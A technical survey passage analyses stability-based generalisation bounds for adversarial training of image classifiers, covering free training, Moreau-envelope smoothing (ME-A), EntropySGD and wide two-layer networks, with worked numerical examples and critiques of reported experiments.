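Cheng and colleagues measured image gradients during free training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and reported a lower limit on the order of 0.001. With that value, a_free is about 30,000 and the bound is almost equal to T/(sn), the number of examples drawn divided by the size of the dataset. This bound is trivial because it reflects only the chance that training has used the differing example at all, and it reaches 1 at the end of the first pass.

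Smaller attack steps would reduce a_free, but with g = 0.001 each step would have to be about a hundredth of the radius to keep the extra factor modest. Four such steps would cover only about 4% of the radius, too little for a meaningful attack. Small image gradients are also expected once a network fits its training examples closely, which Xing and colleagues identified as a source of kinks.

Comparing two upper bounds cannot prove that free training generalises better. Cheng and colleagues also quote a lower bound for PGD training, but it applies to one specially built convex loss with constant step sizes. Their experiments on standard image datasets give more direct evidence. Over a similar number of iterations, free training had a considerably smaller generalisation gap than PGD training. They also built a free version of TRADES, which had a smaller generalisation gap than ordinary TRADES.

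Earlier studies that they cite found that models trained with free and PGD training are about equally robust on test data. If so, a smaller gap means that free training fits its attacked training images less closely, much as data augmentation and weight noise did in the experiments of Xing and colleagues.

Fast adversarial training takes one attack step from a random start. Cheng and colleagues derive a bound for it that is comparable to the bound for free training. However, single-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, which a bound on the generalisation gap does not rule out.

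### Learners that share their weights

The diffusion training of Hosseini and colleagues, which has no connection with diffusion models, changes the order of updates in another way, because neighbouring learners average their weights after every step. Their convex bound for K learners with N examples each is the single-learner bound with KN in place of n:

2L( L_zε + L/(KN) )ηT.

The proof extends the single-learner argument by showing that averaging leaves two runs no further apart than the largest distance among the learners being averaged. The attack therefore still adds at most ηκ to the distance in each round. Adding learners reduces the second term in the bracket but not the first. With L = L_z = 1 and the ten learners and 100 examples of the paper's logistic-regression test, the attack term is larger than the second term for any ε above 0.01.

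Hosseini and colleagues say that cooperation improves generalisation by effectively enlarging each learner's dataset. Their bound does not support this, because it is the same for learners that never communicate. The bound compares the population loss with the average loss over all KN examples. An isolated learner has never used most of these, so they are equivalent to test examples. If the average covered only the learner's own N examples, the second term would be L/N, which is ten times as large in their experiment.

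The smaller gap among fully connected learners in the logistic-regression test is better evidence that cooperation helps. The gap may be smaller because the attacks push different learners in different directions and averaging cancels part of the movement. Under the proof's assumptions, every push adds to the separation, so no movement cancels.

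## Smoothing the robust loss with the Moreau envelope (2022–2024)

The attack term in the stability bounds arises because steps on shared examples can push two training runs apart at a kink of the robust loss. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) remove this term by smoothing the robust loss as a function of the weights, without changing the attack. Their algorithm, Moreau envelope-A (ME-A), solves a series of strongly convex problems whose exact solutions are stable even if the loss has kinks. But in their experiments, weight averaging alone does about as well.

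### The envelope of the absolute value

The Moreau envelope of a function f is

M(u) = min over w of [ f(w) + (p/2)‖w − u‖² ].

A larger penalty weight p keeps w closer to u, so M stays closer to f and is smoothed less. Many papers use the envelope parameter μ = 1/p instead.

For f(w) = |w|, one can solve the minimisation by hand. If u is above 1/p, the best w is u − 1/p, and if u is below −1/p, it is u + 1/p. In between, the best w is zero. Substituting these values gives

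- M(u) = pu²/2 for |u| ≤ 1/p,
- M(u) = |u| − 1/(2p) for |u| > 1/p.

With p = 10, the envelope M is the parabola 5u² for u between −0.1 and 0.1 and a straight line on either side. Its slope rises steadily from −1 to 1 across that interval, while the slope of |w| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Both functions have their minimum at zero.

The envelope also stops the two copies of the one-dimensional robust classifier from separating. With ε = 0.6, one gradient step of size 0.1 on the robust loss increases the distance between them from 0.02 to about 0.04. The same step on the envelope with p = 10 slightly reduces the distance, from 0.02 to 0.0199.

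### Same minimisers, smoother gradient

ME-A takes the envelope M of the whole training robust loss R̂, and M has the same global minimisers as R̂. Setting w = u in the definition gives M(u) ≤ R̂(u), and M(u) cannot be lower than the minimum of R̂ because the penalty is never negative. M therefore equals that minimum at every minimiser of R̂. Conversely, if M(u) equals the minimum of R̂, the penalty must be zero, so w = u and u minimises R̂.

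If R̂ is convex, the penalised problem is p-strongly convex and has a single solution, which we can call w(u). The gradient of the envelope is then

∇M(u) = p(u − w(u)).

The gradient of M changes by at most p times the change in u, even if R̂ has kinks. Let u₁ and u₂ be two points with solutions w₁ and w₂, and let a = u₁ − u₂ and b = w₁ − w₂. At each solution, the penalty balances a subgradient of R̂, so R̂ has subgradients p(u₁ − w₁) at w₁ and p(u₂ − w₂) at w₂. Their difference is p(a − b), and its inner product with b is non-negative because R̂ is convex, so ⟨a − b, b⟩ ≥ 0. Expanding ‖a‖² as ‖a − b‖² + ‖b‖² + 2⟨a − b, b⟩ then shows that ‖a − b‖ ≤ ‖a‖. Since the gradient of M changes by p(a − b), M is p-smooth.

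The same balance shows that the gradient of M is never longer than L, so w(u) is always within L/p of u.

If R̂ is only ρ-weakly convex, the penalised problem is still (p − ρ)-strongly convex when p > ρ. The envelope may not be convex, but it is smooth with constant max(p, pρ/(p − ρ)), which equals 2ρ when p = 2ρ. The robust loss inherits weak convexity from the ordinary loss, so ρ does not have to grow with ε.

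### Why the inner solution is stable

Suppose two neighbouring training sets S and S′ share the same centre u, and let w and w′ be the solutions of their penalised problems. At w′, the gradient for S′ is zero. Switching to S replaces one loss out of n, and no gradient of that loss is longer than L, so the gradient for S at w′ has length at most 2L/n. Strong convexity makes it at least p‖w − w′‖, and hence

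‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2L/(np).

No κ term appears because the exact solution depends on the whole training loss, not on the local slope on either side of a kink, and the two training sets being compared share all but one example.

Now consider gradient descent on the envelope with step size α. At the same u, the two gradients differ by at most p · 2L/(np) = 2L/n. If α ≤ 2/p, the smooth convex argument of Hardt and colleagues shows that the step cannot increase the existing distance between the runs. The distance therefore grows by at most 2Lα/n per step, and after T steps

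gap ≤ 2L²αT/n.

This is the bound for ordinary training on a smooth convex loss, and it does not contain κ. With L = 1, n = 50,000 and αT = 782, it equals 0.031 for any attack radius. The linear bound for SGD with the same sum of step sizes was 47 at ε = 0.03.

For weakly convex losses, outer steps can move the runs further apart, as in the non-convex analysis of SGD. With step sizes c/t, the bound has order T^q/n, again with no separate attack term. For example, with L = ρ = 1, p = 2 and c = 0.25, the recursion gives a gap of at most 3√T/n, which is 0.017 after 78,200 outer steps. For SGD with the same step sizes and κ = 0.06, the bound is 0.23.

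Xiao and colleagues describe ME-A as the first algorithm with proven uniform stability on weakly convex, non-smooth problems. The losses of ReLU networks are generally not weakly convex. For example, with the logistic loss, label +1 and output max(0, w), the loss's slope drops from 0 to −½ at w = 0, and adding a squared term cannot make that corner convex. Zhang, Wang and Arora apply the Moreau envelope to two-layer networks, for which one can work out the constants.

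### Stopping time for the smoothed problem

Smoothing does not remove the reason to stop early, because the bound on the gap still grows with T. For convex losses, the standard optimisation error of gradient descent on the envelope is D²/(2αT), where D is the initial distance from the minimiser. If training ends by returning the inner solution w(u), its robust training loss is no higher than M(u), and the bound on the gap grows by only 2L²/(np). Ignoring that small addition,

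excess risk ≤ D²/(2αT) + 2L²αT/n.

The sum is smallest when αT = D√n/(2L), where it equals 2DL/√n. With L = 1, D = 10 and n = 50,000, αT is 1,118 and the bound is 0.09. The bounds for SGD at ε = 0.03 were 4.9 with the linear term and 0.41 with the square-root term. Training five times too long on the smoothed problem raises the bound to 0.23. Under these assumptions, training too long is about as harmful as it is without an attack.

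*Smoothed-SGDmax*, a 2022 workshop paper by Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, describes an earlier form of the algorithm and also proves a lower bound. If an algorithm reaches a training loss of 1/s after T steps, its adversarial generalisation gap is at least of order s/n in the worst case. The smoothed algorithm attains this order. Guaranteeing a lower training loss therefore means a larger worst-case gap, and smoothing can't remove the trade-off that early stopping exploits.

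### Moreau envelope-A step by step

The algorithm keeps two sets of weights: w, which it trains, and u, which follows w slowly. Each outer step works as follows.

1. Hold u fixed and draw a batch of training examples.
2. Attack the batch at the current weights w, as in ordinary adversarial training, and compute the gradient g of the loss at the attacked inputs.
3. Update w ← w − η(g + p(w − u)), where the second term pulls w back towards u.
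4. Repeat these updates N times, so that w approaches the solution w(u) of the penalised problem.
5. Update u ← τu + (1 − τ)w, with τ between 0 and 1.

The last update is a gradient step on the envelope. Substituting w = w(u) and the formula for ∇M gives u − ((1 − τ)/p)∇M(u), so the outer step size is α = (1 − τ)/p. With p = 1 and τ = 0.999, for example, α is 0.001.

Xiao and colleagues use an ℓ1 loss for their toy experiment. SGD can be very unstable on such a loss because the loss has a kink at zero in every weight. Suppose the loss is the sum of the absolute values of 10,000 weights. All weights equal 0.001 in one run and −0.001 in the other, so the runs are 0.2 apart. One gradient step of size 0.01 moves the weights to −0.009 and 0.009, which increases the distance to 1.8. A step of the same size on the envelope with p = 10 moves them to 0.0009 and −0.0009, which reduces the distance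 to 0.18.

### Accuracy and cost of the inner loop

The stability proof assumes that the inner loop finds w(u) exactly. If it misses by a distance ξ in each run, every outer step can add another 2αpξ to the distance between the runs. To keep this addition no larger than the 2Lα/n added by the differing example, ξ must be at most L/(np). For 50,000 examples, L = 1 and p = 1, this limit is 0.00002.

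The inner SGD loop could need on the order of n² steps to reach this accuracy, because the usual worst-case guarantee on a p-strongly convex problem is a squared distance to the minimiser of order L²/(p²N) after N steps. For CIFAR-10, that is 2.5 billion single-example gradients per outer step. A whole run of 200 epochs computes only ten million, so the stability theorem does not cover training runs of practical length.

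Xiao and colleagues say that ME-A achieves uniform stability with no additional computational overhead. An inner step does take almost the same compute as a step of ordinary adversarial training, because adding p(w − u) takes far less than an attack. The number of steps can also be comparable with that of a stable version of SGD, if p is small enough that a few outer steps suffice. Bassily and colleagues obtained a bound of the same order for SGD on convex losses by using n² tiny steps. But the usual SGD schedule on CIFAR-10 does not meet the conditions for that bound either.

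### Smoothing each example separately

One could instead smooth each example's loss and run SGD on the smoothed losses. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (2019) analyses this approach for convex losses under differential privacy, which limits how much an algorithm's output can reveal about any one person's data. Smoothing a loss with penalty weight p lowers it by at most L²/(2p), so p must grow like √n to keep this error at order 1/√n.

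Smoothing each example's loss separately changes the minimiser of the training loss. For the loss |w − z| and training examples 0, 0 and 1, the average loss is smallest at w = 0. Smoothing each term with p = 10 before averaging moves the minimiser to 0.05, because the smoothed losses of the two examples at zero are nearly flat close to zero. Smoothing the average instead leaves the minimiser at zero.

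Separate smoothing also takes far more computation, because it requires a new minimisation for every example in every batch. In *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, the total number of gradient evaluations is n²T²b, where b is the batch size. For fixed privacy settings, T is of order n and b of order √n, so the total is of order n^4.5, or about 10²¹ for 50,000 examples, ignoring constants. Each minimisation must be very accurate, and its solution is used for only one update, whereas ME-A solves one problem for the whole training set and each inner step also trains the network. Part of the total is due to privacy, which is the reason for the large batches.

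### Weight decay and proximal steps

If τ = 0, the outer step moves u all the way to w(u). This is the proximal point method, which repeatedly minimises the loss plus a penalty on moving away from the last solution. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) notes, in discussing earlier work, that a proximal step is equivalent to a gradient step on the Moreau envelope. ME-A can therefore be seen as a proximal method that moves u only part of the way to w(u) at each step.

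Weight decay adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, which is the same penalty with its centre fixed at zero. The exact minimiser again moves by at most 2L/(λn) when one example changes. If D is the length of the weights that minimise the original training loss, the penalty raises the training loss by at most λD²/2. The excess risk is thus at most

2L²/(λn) + λD²/2,

and the best λ, which is 2L/(D√n), gives 2DL/√n, exactly the bound for the smoothed problem. With L = 1, D = 10 and n = 50,000, this λ is 0.0009, close to the 0.0005 that Xiao and colleagues used in their 2022 experiments.

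Moving the centre therefore does not improve this bound for convex losses. The attack term disappears in both cases because training solves a strongly convex problem accurately.

Moving the centre matters more for weakly convex losses. With ρ = 1, weight decay makes the problem strongly convex only if λ exceeds 1, which is 2,000 times the usual 0.0005. A penalty that strong would keep the network from fitting its training images. ME-A can use such a large penalty weight because its penalty is zero when w = u, so the global minimisers stay the same.

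### Results on CIFAR-10

In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, ME-A reduced robust overfitting. They also used AutoAttack to measure robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, including for some networks trained with extra data. ME-A raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 51.66% with the standard robust loss and from 51.91% to 55.23% with TRADES.

The two baselines match, to two decimal places, the figures Gowal and colleagues reported for early-stopped networks in 2020. If Xiao and colleagues took them from that work, the gains also include the effect of any other differences between the two training set-ups.

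Weight averaging could also account for much of the gain. Gowal and colleagues gained 1.41 points from a moving average alone, more than the 0.86 points that ME-A added with the standard robust loss. The 3.32-point gain with TRADES is harder to attribute to averaging alone, but the stability theorem does not explain why ME-A would help almost four times as much with TRADES as with the standard loss.

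### Does the penalty add anything to averaging?

Setting p = 0 removes the penalty that pulls the weights towards u. The inner loop is then ordinary adversarial training, and the outer step keeps an exponential moving average of the weights, so ME-A becomes a form of SWA. Comparing this case with p > 0 can therefore isolate the effect of the penalty.

Xiao and colleagues ran this test in an ablation, which used a different set-up from the results above. SWA reached 63.17% robust accuracy. The other values of p gave between 62.40% and 63.86%, or from 0.77 points below SWA to 0.69 points above it. Each of these accuracies has a standard error of about 0.5 points. Picking the best of several values on the same images also favours ME-A, so the ablation does not show a clear benefit from the penalty.

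In theory, the penalty should matter a great deal. Since α = (1 − τ)/p, the convex bound on the gap is

2L²(1 − τ)T/(pn).

For fixed τ and T, halving p doubles this bound, and at p = 0 it gives no guarantee. The accuracies don't depend on p in a comparable way. The actual gap need not change with its upper bound, and the experiments did not solve the inner problems to the accuracy the theorem requires. The experiments are good evidence that the algorithm works, but they don't show that the proven stability is the reason. Training paired networks on neighbouring datasets, with p = 0 and with p > 0, would test this explanation more directly.

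Xiao and colleagues proved in 2022 that SWA halves the convex bound on the gap. In their 2024 paper, they treat SWA as not uniformly stable, meaning that its bound does not go to zero as n grows. SWA can improve stability without being uniformly stable in this sense, because the halved bound still contains the attack term. With L = 1, κ = 0.06 and ηT = 782, the halved bound stays at about 23 even with unlimited data.

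The conclusion that SWA is unstable rests on Bassily and colleagues' lower bound for averaged weights, since a large upper bound alone could not prove it. The lower bound applies to specially built convex losses, so SWA may still be quite stable on the losses of trained image classifiers.

### EntropySGD

The Moreau envelope depends only on the best weights near u. EntropySGD, an algorithm originally developed for ordinary training, instead averages over all nearby weights, giving more influence to those with low loss. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, apply it to the robust loss. It minimises

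F(u) = −log ∫ exp( −R̂(w) − (p/2)‖w − u‖² ) dw.

The gradient of F is p(u − E[w]), where the expectation is over weights drawn with probability proportional to the exponential in the integral. The gradient of the Moreau envelope has the same form, but uses the single best set of weights instead of the mean of nearby weights. Xing and colleagues also averaged over nearby weights by adding noise, but their noise did not favour weights with low loss.

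For any non-negative loss, Kanai and colleagues prove that F is smooth on bounded sets of weights, even if the robust loss is not. The smoothness constant is at most p + p²V, where V measures the spread of the sampled weights. The result does not require convexity. It does not bound the generalisation gap, which would also require showing that E[w] changes little when one training example changes.

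They also study where kinks are likely. If the worst input lies inside the perturbation ball and the loss curves downwards there at a rate of at least c in every direction, the robust loss is locally smooth with constant β + L_z²/c. On the boundary of the ball, they obtain a similar result for ℓ2 attacks but not for ℓ∞ attacks. Many defences aim to make the loss flatter in the input, but this reduces c and can therefore make the robust loss less smooth in the weights.

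In their experiments, Kanai and colleagues used p = 0.03 and trained with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They compared EntropySGD with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which favours flat regions by perturbing the weights during training to raise the loss. The table gives average robust accuracy over three runs.

| Dataset, network and test attack | Adversarial training | With EntropySGD | With AWP | With both |
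|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers, AutoAttack | 48.0% | 49.2% | 49.9% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 34 layers (wide), AutoAttack | 51.9% | 53.3% | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| SVHN, 18 layers, PGD | 53.1% | 59.1% | 59.3% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers, PGD | 27.7% | 28.7% | 31.0% | 30.9% |

EntropySGD improved plain adversarial training in every row and took almost the same time per run. It reduced overfitting, with lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy than SGD. All four methods used early stopping based on robust test accuracy, which makes the absolute figures somewhat optimistic.

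As with ME-A, it is hard to separate the effect of smoothing from that of averaging. EntropySGD estimates E[w] by averaging the weights from an inner loop of 20 or 30 steps, and Kanai and colleagues did not compare it with ordinary weight averaging.

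## Bounds for two-layer networks, with early stopping and smoothing (2024)

The general stability bounds for non-convex losses contain constants that are unknown for trained networks. Zhang and colleagues work out these constants for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. The robust loss of such a network is weakly convex and gets closer to convex as the network widens. Adversarial training of a wide enough network is therefore almost as stable as training on a convex loss, if training is not too long.

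This result holds for any data distribution. By contrast, Wang, Zhang and Arora's *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* relies on an assumption about the distribution to prove that networks can fit noisy training data and still generalise well under attack.

### The network and the attack

The network has m hidden units and gives an input x the score

f(x; w) = Σₛ aₛ φ(⟨wₛ, x⟩),

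where wₛ contains the weights of hidden unit s. Training changes only these hidden weights. The output weights aₛ stay fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m. Labels are +1 or −1, and the loss is the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−y f(x; w))).

The slope of the activation function φ is at most 1 in absolute value and changes at a rate of at most H. ReLU has no finite H, but smoothed versions do. For example, log(1 + exp(sz))/s differs from ReLU by at most about 0.69/s and has H = s/4.

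The bounds assume that every input, including any the attacker may choose, has length at most C. The perturbation set can otherwise be anything, and training can start from any weights w₀, such as random weights or those of a pre-trained network. The loss gradient with respect to the weights then has length at most C, because each of the m hidden units contributes a piece of length at most C/√m, and the squared lengths add up to at most C².

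The attack only has to reach a loss within β of the maximum, where β is now a tolerance, not a smoothness constant. Xing and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues instead limited the distance between the input the attack finds and the worst-case input. A limit on the loss is often easier to meet, because two distant inputs can have nearly the same loss. For PGD on a network, though, β is unknown.

### Why width makes the robust loss nearly convex

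Let u and v be two settings of the hidden weights, and let x̃ be the worst input for u. The proof of weak convexity has three steps.

1. The attacker can also choose x̃ at v, so the robust loss h(v) is at least the ordinary loss at v on x̃.
2. The logistic loss is convex in the score, so its value at v is at least its value at u plus its slope there times the change in the score. This slope is never larger than 1 in size.
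3. The change in the score is almost linear in the change of weights. For hidden unit s, the error of the linear approximation is at most (1/√m)(H/2)⟨vₛ − uₛ, x̃⟩². Over all units, these errors add up to at most HC²‖v − u‖²/(2√m).

With g for the loss gradient at u on x̃, it follows that

h(v) ≥ h(u) + ⟨g, v − u⟩ − (ρ/2)‖v − u‖², where ρ = HC²/√m.

The robust loss is therefore ρ-weakly convex. For H = C = 1, ρ is 0.1 with 100 hidden units and 0.01 with 10,000.

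Width reduces the curvature but not the largest possible gradient. The gradient combines contributions from all the hidden units, so its length can be C at any width. Each unit's contribution to the score depends only on its own weights, so the second derivatives of the score form separate blocks, one per unit. The largest curvature of the score is therefore the largest curvature of any block, which is at most HC²/√m.

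With H = C = 1 and 10,000 hidden units, the downward curvature of the ordinary loss is at most 0.01. Every smooth function is weakly convex, but using only that fact would give a much less precise bound of about 0.26. This smoothness constant includes 0.25 from the logistic function, which only curves upwards and so does not work against convexity.

The argument adapts one from Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, which showed that in ordinary training with the squared loss, the negative eigenvalues of the loss's second-derivative matrix shrink as 1/√m. But the slope of the squared loss grows with the prediction error, and their limit on the curvature also grows with the distance between the two weight settings. Their full bound requires a width of order (ηT)⁵. The logistic loss has a slope of at most 1, and with it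 Zhang and colleagues require a width of only order (ηT)². For ηT = 100, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 hidden units instead of ten billion.

A network of this width can still behave differently from a linear model. At a distance D from the starting weights, its scores can differ from their linear approximation by up to HC²D²/(2√m). This bound is 0.5 for m = 10,000 units, H = C = 1 and D = 10. Kernel analyses of wide networks need the difference to be close to zero.

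### The stability bound

Zhang and colleagues first consider full-batch gradient descent. Two runs on neighbouring training sets have weights u and v, and their average gradients on the shared examples are g and g′. For a convex loss and an exact attack, the inner product ⟨g − g′, u − v⟩ is never negative. Here weak convexity gives

⟨g − g′, u − v⟩ ≥ −ρ‖u − v‖² − 2β.

Substituting this into the formula for the squared distance after a step shows that the shared examples multiply the squared distance between the runs by at most 1 + 2ρη and add at most 4C²η² + 4βη to it. The example that differs contributes only 1/n of the gradient, so it adds at most 2Cη/n to the distance itself.

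Over T steps, the repeated multiplication increases the distance by a factor of about exp(ρηT). For H = C = 1 and ηT = 100, this factor is about 22,000 with 100 hidden units, 2.7 with 10,000 and 1.1 with a million. Zhang and colleagues keep it bounded by requiring

m ≥ H²C⁴η²(T + 1)²,

which is the same as ρη(T + 1) ≤ 1. The distance between the two runs is then at most a constant times

Cη√T + CηT/n + √(βηT).

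With an exact attack, this bound has the same form as Xing and colleagues' bound for convex losses, including the η√T term that comes from kinks.

The last term is small only if the attack is very accurate. At ηT = 100 and β = 0.01, the term is 1, so an attack that falls short of the maximum loss by 0.01 can make the bound useless. Keeping the term at or below 0.1 for the same ηT requires β to be at most 0.0001.

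The table gives the other two terms for H = C = 1, an exact attack, η = 0.01 and n = 50,000, with all constant factors set to 1.

| Steps T | Hidden units needed | η√T | ηT/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.32 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 3.2 | 0.02 |

The bound reaches 1 at about 10,000 steps, almost entirely because of the η√T term. At that number of steps, the network needs about 10,000 hidden units, or 31 million trained weights for CIFAR-10 images.

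At the smallest permitted width, the constants in the proof multiply the bound by about 9, so it is 9 instead of 1 after 10,000 steps. For a network with 10,000 hidden units, the bound with all its constants reaches 1 after about 785 steps. Each of these steps uses the whole training set, but their sizes add up to only 7.85, as much as in two epochs of SGD with batches of 128 and the same step size.

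### From stability to test loss

In the standard argument, the robust loss is C-Lipschitz, so the generalisation gap is at most C times the distance between the two runs. Zhang and colleagues improve this bound when the loss is small. If the logistic loss on an example is ℓ, its slope with respect to the score has size 1 − e^(−ℓ), which is at most ℓ. When a network's loss is low, it therefore changes slowly with the weights.

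Let α stand for C times the bound on the distance. The expected gap is then at most α times the expected test loss, and rearranging gives

E R(w) ≤ E R̂(w) / (1 − α) if α < 1.

For example, if the training loss is 0.1 and α is 0.5, the test loss is at most 0.2 and the gap at most 0.1. The standard argument would allow a gap of 0.5.

It remains to bound the training loss, which depends on how far gradient descent has to go from its starting weights. Zhang and colleagues measure this by the regularised training loss

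Δ = min over w of [ R̂(w) + 2‖w − w₀‖²/(ηT) ].

Δ is small if some network near the starting weights has a low robust loss on the training set. The penalty on distance weakens as training gets longer.

The main theorem states that, for some step t between 0 and T,

E R(wₜ) ≤ (E Δ + C²η/2 + β) / (1 − α).

The term C²η/2 allows for steps that overshoot a kink. Zhang and colleagues note that it is unavoidable for non-smooth losses, even convex ones.

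The theorem applies to any starting weights, but a poor start makes Δ large. Moving the weights by a distance D changes any score by at most CD. If all scores start at zero, a robust loss of 0.01 requires attacked scores of about 4.6, so the weights must move at least 4.6/C. From this start, with C = 1 and ηT = 100, Δ is at least 0.20 even on the easiest possible data. With ηT = 10 it is at least 0.50, not far below the loss of 0.69 for a network that scores every input zero.

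Zhang and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained model could be a good starting point for training. This helps only if the model is already fairly robust. If attacks lower a typical score to −5, the weights have to move by about 9.6/C to raise it to 4.6. For C = 1 and ηT = 100, the penalty in Δ is then 1.8. Rescaling the images does not help, because halving the length of the inputs doubles the distance the weights have to move, so the product CD stays the same.

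The perturbation size ε also affects the bound through Δ, because a larger ε can increase the robust training loss of nearby networks or force the weights to move further. Xiao and colleagues' objection to bounds without ε therefore applies to α but not to the whole test-loss bound. However, α does not shrink to its value for ordinary training as ε goes to zero. Zhang and colleagues recover the ordinary bound only by removing the attack entirely and dropping the η√T term.

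### How the test-loss bound depends on T

The test-loss bound improves with longer training if the step size is of order 1/(C²√T), small enough to keep α below 1/11. For any fixed weights w, some step t up to T then satisfies

E R(wₜ) ≤ 1.1 R(w) + a term of order (C²‖w − w₀‖² + 1)/√T.

The network's width must be at least of order T, the number of training steps. T can be at most of order n² or 1/β², whichever is smaller, where n is the number of training examples. If a network close to its initialisation has almost no robust loss on new data, the bound falls as 1/√T and reaches order 1/n at T = n². For 50,000 examples, that would take 2.5 billion full-batch steps and a hidden layer of about 2.5 billion units.

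If no nearby network has a low robust loss, the factor 1.1 matters. When the best attainable loss is 0.5, the bound never falls below 0.55, however long training lasts. Removing this excess requires α to go to zero. To make α of order e, Zhang and colleagues suggest, among other choices,

n = 1/e², T = 1/e⁴, η = e/√T and β = e³.

This is again the schedule with T = n² and η = n^(−3/2) that Bassily and colleagues used for convex losses. For e = 0.01, this gives 10,000 examples, 100 million steps of size 0.000001 and an attack within 0.000001 of the maximum loss. The excess risk is then of order 1/√n for a network with width of order n.

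### Two meanings of early stopping

Zhang and colleagues conclude that early stopping can control the generalisation bound. In their analysis, early stopping can mean limiting the length of the training run or choosing among its checkpoints.

The limit comes from the width condition, which one can also write roughly as

T ≤ √m/(HC²η).

Zhang and colleagues interpret this limit on training time as early stopping and consider it consistent with experiments, including those of Rice and colleagues. But the limit only marks where the proof no longer applies. A network may still generalise well after passing it, or overfit before reaching it. The limit also rises as the learning rate falls, whereas Rice and colleagues saw robust test error rise soon after they lowered the learning rate.

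The optimisation part of the proof holds for any T, but exceeding this limit improves the guarantee for the training loss only a little. The guarantee contains a penalty of about 0.79ρ‖w − w₀‖² at the limit, which falls to 0.5ρ‖w − w₀‖² for an unlimited number of steps. A wider network reduces the penalty much further, because ρ shrinks as the width grows.

Choosing a checkpoint is necessary because the test-loss theorem guarantees only that some step up to T is good. With a kinked loss, a gradient step can raise the training loss, so the last step may not be the best. With the smooth loss that Richards and Kuzborskij studied, the training loss falls at every step, so it is lowest at the last one. The theorem's checkpoint therefore protects against an unstable training loss, not the rising test loss that early stopping addresses in the experiments.

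The gap itself needs no such choice. The stability bound applies at every step, so the expected gap is at most α even at the end of training. Zhang and colleagues also give a bound for the best step in the last tenth of the run:

gap ≤ (17α/(1 − α)) · (E Δ + C²η/2 + β).

The factor 17 appears because the proof bounds only a weighted average of the training loss over the whole run, and the loss in the last tenth could be much higher than this average. With α = 0.1 and a bracketed term of 0.20, the formula gives 0.38, while the simple bound is 0.1. The formula improves on the simple bound only when the bracketed term is below about 0.05.

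The theorem also cannot show that test loss eventually rises. With a fixed step size, its right-hand side increases once α gets close to 1. But a longer run still contains the earlier checkpoints, so a guarantee for the best checkpoint from the first 1,000 steps still holds after 10,000.

The bound does suggest a stopping time when the robust loss cannot get close to zero. Suppose the best network within distance D has loss r. For small α, the excess over r is then roughly

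rα + 2D²/(ηT).

The first part grows during training and the second shrinks. With r = 0.3, D = C = 1, η = 0.0001, n = 50,000 and the other constants set to 1, the sum is smallest at about ηT = 120. Without the η√T term, as in ordinary training, the minimum would be at about ηT = 580. The bound is therefore smallest after less training when there is an attack. Richards and Kuzborskij use the same trade-off for noisy labels and prove that gradient descent with early stopping approaches the lowest possible test loss as n grows, if the network is wide enough.

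### One pass of stochastic gradient descent

For SGD that uses each example only once, Zhang and colleagues obtain a simpler guarantee. At the same width as before, some step t up to T satisfies, for every fixed w,

E R(wₜ) ≤ R(w) + ‖w − w₀‖²/(η(T + 1)) + C²η/2 + β.

This bound has no stability term and no factor of 1.1, because every example is new, as in the first pass of ordinary SGD. With η = 1/√T, the excess over R(w) is of order 1/√T.

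This formula has no hidden constants. One pass over 50,000 examples with C = 1 and η = 0.0045 needs about 50,000 hidden units. On the easiest data, with zero initial scores and an exact attack, the bound is 0.09. The theorem does not cover repeated passes over the data.

### Gradient descent on the Moreau envelope

To remove the η√T term, Zhang and colleagues run gradient descent on the Moreau envelope of the training robust loss, as Xiao and colleagues did in 2024. The envelope parameter μ must be at least as large as the step size η and at most √m/(2HC²), so that the inner problem is strongly convex. If the inner solutions are exact, the distance between the two runs is at most a constant times

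CηT/n.

The 2024 result of Xiao and colleagues for weakly convex losses required step sizes of at most μ/t. With μ = 0.01, these add up to only 0.1 over 10,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues can keep the step size constant at 0.01, which gives a total of 100 over the same number of steps, because a wide network's loss is nearly convex.

In the earlier example with 10,000 steps and 10,000 hidden units, the stability term falls from about 1 to 0.002 with constants set to 1. With the constants from the proof, it is about 0.7. Most of the increase from 0.002 comes from using the smallest permitted width, and widening the network to a million hidden units would lower the term to about 0.02. For plain gradient descent, the same widening lowers the bound only from 9 to 3.6, because η√T remains.

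Smoothing helps the test-loss bound less. The envelope lies below the robust loss by up to C²μ, so this amount replaces C²η/2 in the bound:

E R(wₜ) ≤ (E Δ + C²μ) / (1 − α).

Since μ is at least η, the new term is at least twice the old one. The next table shows the resulting bounds for 10,000 hidden units, 50,000 examples and ηT = 100. It uses constants of 1 in α and Δ = 0.20, the lowest possible value when training starts with zero scores.

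| Method | η | Steps | α | Bound on test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.0 | None |
| Gradient descent | 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Gradient descent | 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Envelope with μ = 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.21 |

Plain gradient descent needs smaller steps, and many more of them, to approach the bound for the envelope. Zhang and colleagues similarly note in their conference slides that keeping η√T small requires a very small learning rate.

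With step sizes and μ of order 1/(C²√T), Zhang and colleagues give the smoothed method a test-loss guarantee with the same factor of 1.1, the same order 1/√T and the same limit of order n² on T as for plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent can match this order because α only has to stay below a fixed number, which a step size proportional to 1/√T ensures. If a nearby network has almost no robust loss, making α even smaller barely changes the bound.

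The difference is larger when the best attainable loss is well above zero. For T much smaller than n², the smoothed method has a much smaller α, so a factor close to 1 can replace 1.1. Taking η = μ = 1/√n and T = n makes α, C²μ and the distance penalty all of order 1/√n. The smoothed method therefore reaches an excess risk of order 1/√n after n outer steps, compared with n² steps for plain gradient descent.

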